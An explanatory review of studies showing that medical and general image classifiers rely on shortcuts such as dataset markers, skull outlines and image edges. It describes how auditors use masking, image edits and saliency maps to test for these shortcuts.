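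"Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies" tested CNNs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Pixels that mattered least to a model's prediction were repeatedly masked until only 5% of each image, or about 51 pixels, remained. Three CNNs trained on whole images classified 92.5% to 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, within half a point of their accuracy on the whole images. With a random 5% of the pixels, they scored about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Four people shown a sample of the reduced images classified 19.2% correctly on average.

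The search keeps pixels that support the network's prediction, which partly explains the network's high accuracy on the selected fragments. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the fragments alone. On CIFAR-10, these were about as accurate as networks trained on whole images. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a standard version on whole images. But the selected pixels depend on the first network's prediction, which is usually correct, so their arrangement may itself help the new networks identify the class.

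When part of an image is hidden, a model may keep its answer for reasons no person would accept. A model that stays accurate with the background hidden may not recognise the object as a person would, since a few dozen scattered pixels may be enough. If accuracy does not fall when a suspected shortcut is hidden, traces of the shortcut may remain elsewhere in the image, or the model may have switched to other evidence.

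The experiment is weaker evidence about which parts of an image a network normally uses, since one image can contain many sufficient sets. One ResNet18 also classified only 25.8% of the fragments found for another correctly. On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels clustered near the edges of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the search method may explain some of this clustering, because the faster search used for ImageNet also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower search generally found different sets.

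### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

In 2020, many research teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In a 2021 journal article, DeGrave and colleagues examined whether such networks detected the disease or the source of the image. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the original teams had usually published instructions instead of trained models, so the auditors trained their own versions. Their results therefore apply to a type of model rather than any particular team's network.

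The first dataset was built in the usual way, combining 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, all negative for COVID-19, with 408 images from publications and websites, of which 312 were positive. A model could therefore use almost any difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. Joseph Janizek, one of the lead researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. The second dataset looked safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, but they still came from separate collections.

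DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first group's advantage over chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26, which is why the researchers say it lost half its performance.

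This loss appeared before anyone consulted a saliency map, but it didn't show what the networks were using. The researchers also tested other explanations, and found that simpler networks did not close the gap. Counting the Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 raised the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to just 0.74, so the way the datasets defined the disease explained little of the gap.

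The maps, made with expected gradients, pointed to specific possible shortcuts. Some highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources, or arrows that appeared only in the images from publications. Others highlighted the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image. In one positive image, the strongest saliency was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

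DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the saliency maps reflected what the networks relied on. In 100 images that a network had classified as negative, they replaced the tenth of the pixels with the highest saliency scores with pixels from an average positive image. In the plotted results, this moved the output towards "positive" more than replacing random pixels did, although a passage in the supplement describes the shift as going the other way.

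They then edited the suspected features. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The published outputs are log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the table also lists the corresponding probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
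|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they moved or swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the real edit. For the positive image, no random patch had a larger effect, so p was 1/1,001. For each of the other two edits, about four did, which gives p = 0.005.

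These controls make it unlikely that the pasting alone caused the changes. A single marker changed the prediction for one image from a near-certain negative to almost even odds. But the positive image stayed clearly positive without its original marker, and the image with raised shoulders stayed clearly negative, so the network must have used other evidence as well. The p-values compare patches within individual images, so they don't show how often a marker would have a large effect across the dataset.

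DeGrave and colleagues obtained further evidence from a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that learned to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The audited networks reliably assigned the changed images to the new class. This is strong evidence that the generators changed something the networks used, but it doesn't show how much each change mattered, because the generators made many changes at once.

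The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. The networks lost half of their performance on outside data, and some of the rest could come from cues that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure the share. Physics World reports that they advised having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that a network could not infer the diagnosis from the hospital.

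Other work on COVID-19 data supports parts of this account without using saliency maps. Using an occlusion test, Haynes found that networks pretrained on other chest X-rays relied less on areas outside the lungs than networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The networks pretrained on X-rays also lost less performance on external datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for diffuse cues, which region maps tend to miss. It reports that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

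### Ten COVID-19 models trained on hospital data

If badly assembled data caused the problem, better data should help. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published model designs on 20,515 images from a British hospital database. They excluded Leeds-area hospitals from the training set, then tested the models on 11,204 images from Leeds and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

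The best model, Xception Net, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images from the training database, 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. None of the other nine models did better on any of the three tests. Performance carried over well from one group of British hospitals to another, but it was much lower than the AUCs above 0.90 reported in many of the papers that introduced these designs.

Harkness and colleagues then computed maps for positive images that Xception Net had classified correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. A finer gradient method also highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, none of which stood out in the Grad-CAM maps. Because they examined only correct positive predictions, the maps don't show whether these objects also caused false positives.

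The researchers then cropped the images to a box around the lungs and retrained the three best designs. They expected this to remove annotations and other distractions, but the retrained models did slightly worse in Leeds, where Xception Net's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. In Granada, two of the three improved slightly. The researchers suggest that the models did worse in Leeds because they could no longer use shortcuts.

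That explanation is possible, but a fall of 0.01 is no larger than the usual variation between the study's training runs. The crop also left tubes and wires over the chest visible, and maps of the retrained model still highlighted such devices. Removing devices from some images, or adding them to others, would have tested the suspicion more directly.

There was more evidence for a different cue, the direction of the X-ray. Hospitals often X-ray patients from front to back when they are too ill to stand in the usual position. This view made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones, and Xception Net raised more false alarms on it. The highlighted heart borders fit this explanation, because the heart's outline looks different in the two views. However, patients X-rayed this way may also have more lung disease that resembles COVID-19, so the false alarms do not prove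 that the model used the view itself. After cropping and retraining, Xception Net raised even more false alarms on front-to-back images.

Results on the Granada images, all taken in the usual view, give some evidence that the model also responded to disease. Xception Net missed 99% of infected patients whose X-rays looked normal, about 94% of mild cases, about 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. If the model relied only on annotations, there would be no obvious reason for its miss rate to fall as severity rose, although sicker patients may also have more tubes and wires.

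The lower performance in Granada is harder to interpret. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before and 28 days after it, while in Granada the window was only 24 hours either way. The Granada images had also been cropped in advance. An auditor who saw only the fall in AUC could easily mistake the effect of these differences for that of a shortcut.

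### Brain scans with and without the skull

Before analysing a brain scan, researchers often use software to remove the skull and surrounding tissue, leaving the brain on a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examined whether networks use the outline this step creates. The study compared 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease with 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex.

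The researchers trained the same small CNN on eight versions of the scans, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. Each set of four had one version in the original shades of grey and three in pure black and white, each made with a different brightness threshold. A black-and-white scan keeps shapes but loses the contrast between grey and white matter, which can also change in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained the CNN on each version up to 30 times, using ten data splits and three sets of starting weights. The table gives mean accuracy.

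| Version | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy was stable only across the brain-only versions, although the study's abstract describes it as stable across all versions. With normal greys, removing the skull raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons with the brain-only grey version were significant, and 100 of these involved the three least accurate whole-head versions.

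The average layer-wise relevance propagation maps for brain-only scans emphasised the contours of the brain, which suggested that the networks found evidence there. These maps changed only partly when the greys were removed. Maps for normal brain-only scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the black-and-white brain-only versions, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those for the whole-head versions. The black surroundings shared by all the brain-only scans may account for some of the similarity between their maps.

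Retraining with shape alone gave the clearer result, because it showed that a network can reach nearly the same accuracy without shades of grey. The network trained on normal scans could still have used either shape or shading, since its training data contained both.

It is also unclear whether the outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that measures the brain's shape may be using a real sign of the disease. The study calls the effect a shortcut because the processing software draws the outline, and the software's errors could differ between patients and healthy people. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by shifting the outline slightly while leaving the brain unchanged, or by comparing results from several skull-removal programs.

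### X-rays without lungs and eyes without the optic disc

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) began by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would examine. If a model still performs well, it must be using something else. Auditors don't have to guess the shortcut in advance with this approach, but they do need to know where the proper evidence should be.

The study used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with five diagnoses: enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung, and fluid around the lung. DenseNet-121 networks were trained on five versions of the images. One version showed the whole image, two hid the lungs, either along their outlines or with a rectangular box, and two showed only the area inside the outlines or the box.

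Even the networks trained on images with the whole box hidden had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every diagnosis. Part of this performance could come from simple facts about the patient that an X-ray can reveal. A basic classifier using only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. But the networks trained on the masked images did better than this classifier for every diagnosis, so they had used other information too.

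More worryingly, the networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs covered than on images showing only the lungs, where some diagnoses were at or below chance. Both kinds of masked image were unfamiliar to these networks, so blanking alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the masks did not hide the same amount of useful evidence. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are covered, and fluid can collect outside the lung outline.

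To check how much legitimate evidence remained in masked images, Sourget and colleagues showed them to a radiology resident. In images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 instances of disease. One was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. The networks were therefore unlikely to be using signs that doctors recognise, though one reader and a few dozen cases are too few to rule it out.

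Masking had shown that there was usable information outside the lungs, and the researchers used SHAP maps to look for its source. For enlarged hearts, the maps highlighted the heart and, in one patient, a pacemaker. A pacemaker is a plausible shortcut because it often accompanies heart disease, but the researchers did not confirm this by removing one from an image. On images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edges where the researchers could see nothing relevant, so the rest of the information remained unexplained.

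The study also tested the networks on 22,004 whole images from the National Institutes of Health. Those trained without the boxed area scored only 0.52 to 0.58, which suggests they may have learned cues specific to PadChest. But they had never been trained on whole images, so the change in format may explain some of the drop. Even the networks trained on whole images scored only 0.56 to 0.72.

Networks trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye appear to have needed the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors also diagnose glaucoma from the disc, particularly from the ratio between it and the cup at its centre. Using Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs, the researchers trained and tested each network on images altered in the same way. The AUC was 0.68 with the whole image, 0.78 with only the disc, 0.58 without the disc, and 0.44 with a box around the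 disc hidden.

Sourget and colleagues raised doubts with a further test, in which they changed the size of the mask for only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma. They did this because disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement was enough to give a perfect AUC of 1.0, so the size of the visible area strongly affected its answers. It is less certain that this is true of a network trained on whole photographs, which have no artificial edge around the disc.

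The SHAP maps could not show whether the networks measured the size of the disc or its ratio to the cup, because either measurement would use the disc area that the maps highlighted. The maps also highlighted the outer edge of the photograph, where images from the collection's three cameras look different. Comparing the networks' internal features did not help either. The features of whole photographs and of photographs without the disc had a cosine similarity of 0.97, even though removing the disc left little to base a diagnosis on.

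### Adding disease to a healthy X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) added evidence to images instead of removing it. Their image editor, also called RoentMod, takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as "add a lung mass", and produces a changed version of the same patient's image. They used it to test whether models that detect many diseases at once use one disease as evidence for another.

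The researchers first had to check the editor, so two radiologists read 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. The editor added six of eight requested findings in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because it added them less reliably. The editor also made unrequested changes. It enlarged the heart in 92% of images when oedema was requested, and in 35% to 50% when the other findings were requested.

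Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays without any reported disease, added one finding at a time, and ran four published models on the original and edited images. For each disease, they compared the percentiles of the two scores, ranked among the model's scores for that disease. If adding a mass moves the pneumonia score from the 30th to the 80th percentile, the change is 50 percentile points.

All four models showed signs of confusing one disease with another. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model, scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points after the editor added other findings. Ark+, another large model, was affected least, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 points.

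The researchers used saliency maps to trace these responses in one smaller model, comparing the maps before and after each edit. When the score for an unrelated disease rose, saliency had increased on the added finding, not where the unrelated disease would normally appear. The change in scores had already shown that the edit affected the model. The maps helped rule out that the editor had also drawn the unrelated disease in its usual place and that the model had correctly detected it.

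That possibility remains for some combinations. When the editor adds oedema, a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct, because the edit usually did make the heart larger. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Passing healthy X-rays through the editor without asking for any disease would show how much such traces affect the scores.

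Finally, they trained a new model on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and edited versions of them. The table compares its AUC with that of a published model trained only on real images from the same source. Neither model was trained on PadChest images.

| Finding | Same source, real images only | Same source, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
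|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new model also responded much less to unrelated findings in edited images. This is weaker evidence than the results on real X-rays, because the same editor produced both the training and the test edits. Each edited training image had only one added disease, and the model developed an unwanted tendency to give low scores to other diseases whenever one was present.

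The improvement on PadChest for five of the six findings suggests that the edited images helped with real patients. It doesn't prove that removing the shortcut was the reason, since the two models may differ in other details of their training. A better control would be a second model trained the same way but without the edited images.

### What audit frameworks require

A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know more than whether the model relies on a shortcut. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the plan for a review of clinical trials, describes a safety assessment as identifying what errors can occur, how they might harm patients and what failure modes exist. A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as missing pneumonia in patients without a chest tube.

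Liu and colleagues have published a framework for auditing medical AI. *Computer vision in surgery* describes it as a way to identify, record and respond to possible sources of error before and after a system enters use. *Beyond ideals*, a paper on fairness and transparency in medical AI, lists what such frameworks ask auditors to report: the datasets, the materials collected, the test results, the plans for reducing risk, the final decisions and any changes made to the system after the audit.

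An auditor could include saliency maps among the test results, but they are more useful earlier, for suggesting failure modes to test. If maps highlight pacemakers, for example, the auditor can compare error rates in patients with and without pacemakers, then edit some images to see whether the pacemaker itself changes the output. The report should give those error rates and the effect of the edits, and use the maps to explain why the auditor chose that test.

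Of the audits described here, Harkness and colleagues' study comes closest to this kind of report. It broke down errors by sex, age, ethnicity, smoking history and disease severity. Xception Net had an AUC of 0.79 for people who had never smoked and 0.51, about the same as guessing, for current smokers. No saliency map would have revealed that difference, and a hospital could act on it without knowing which part of the image caused it.
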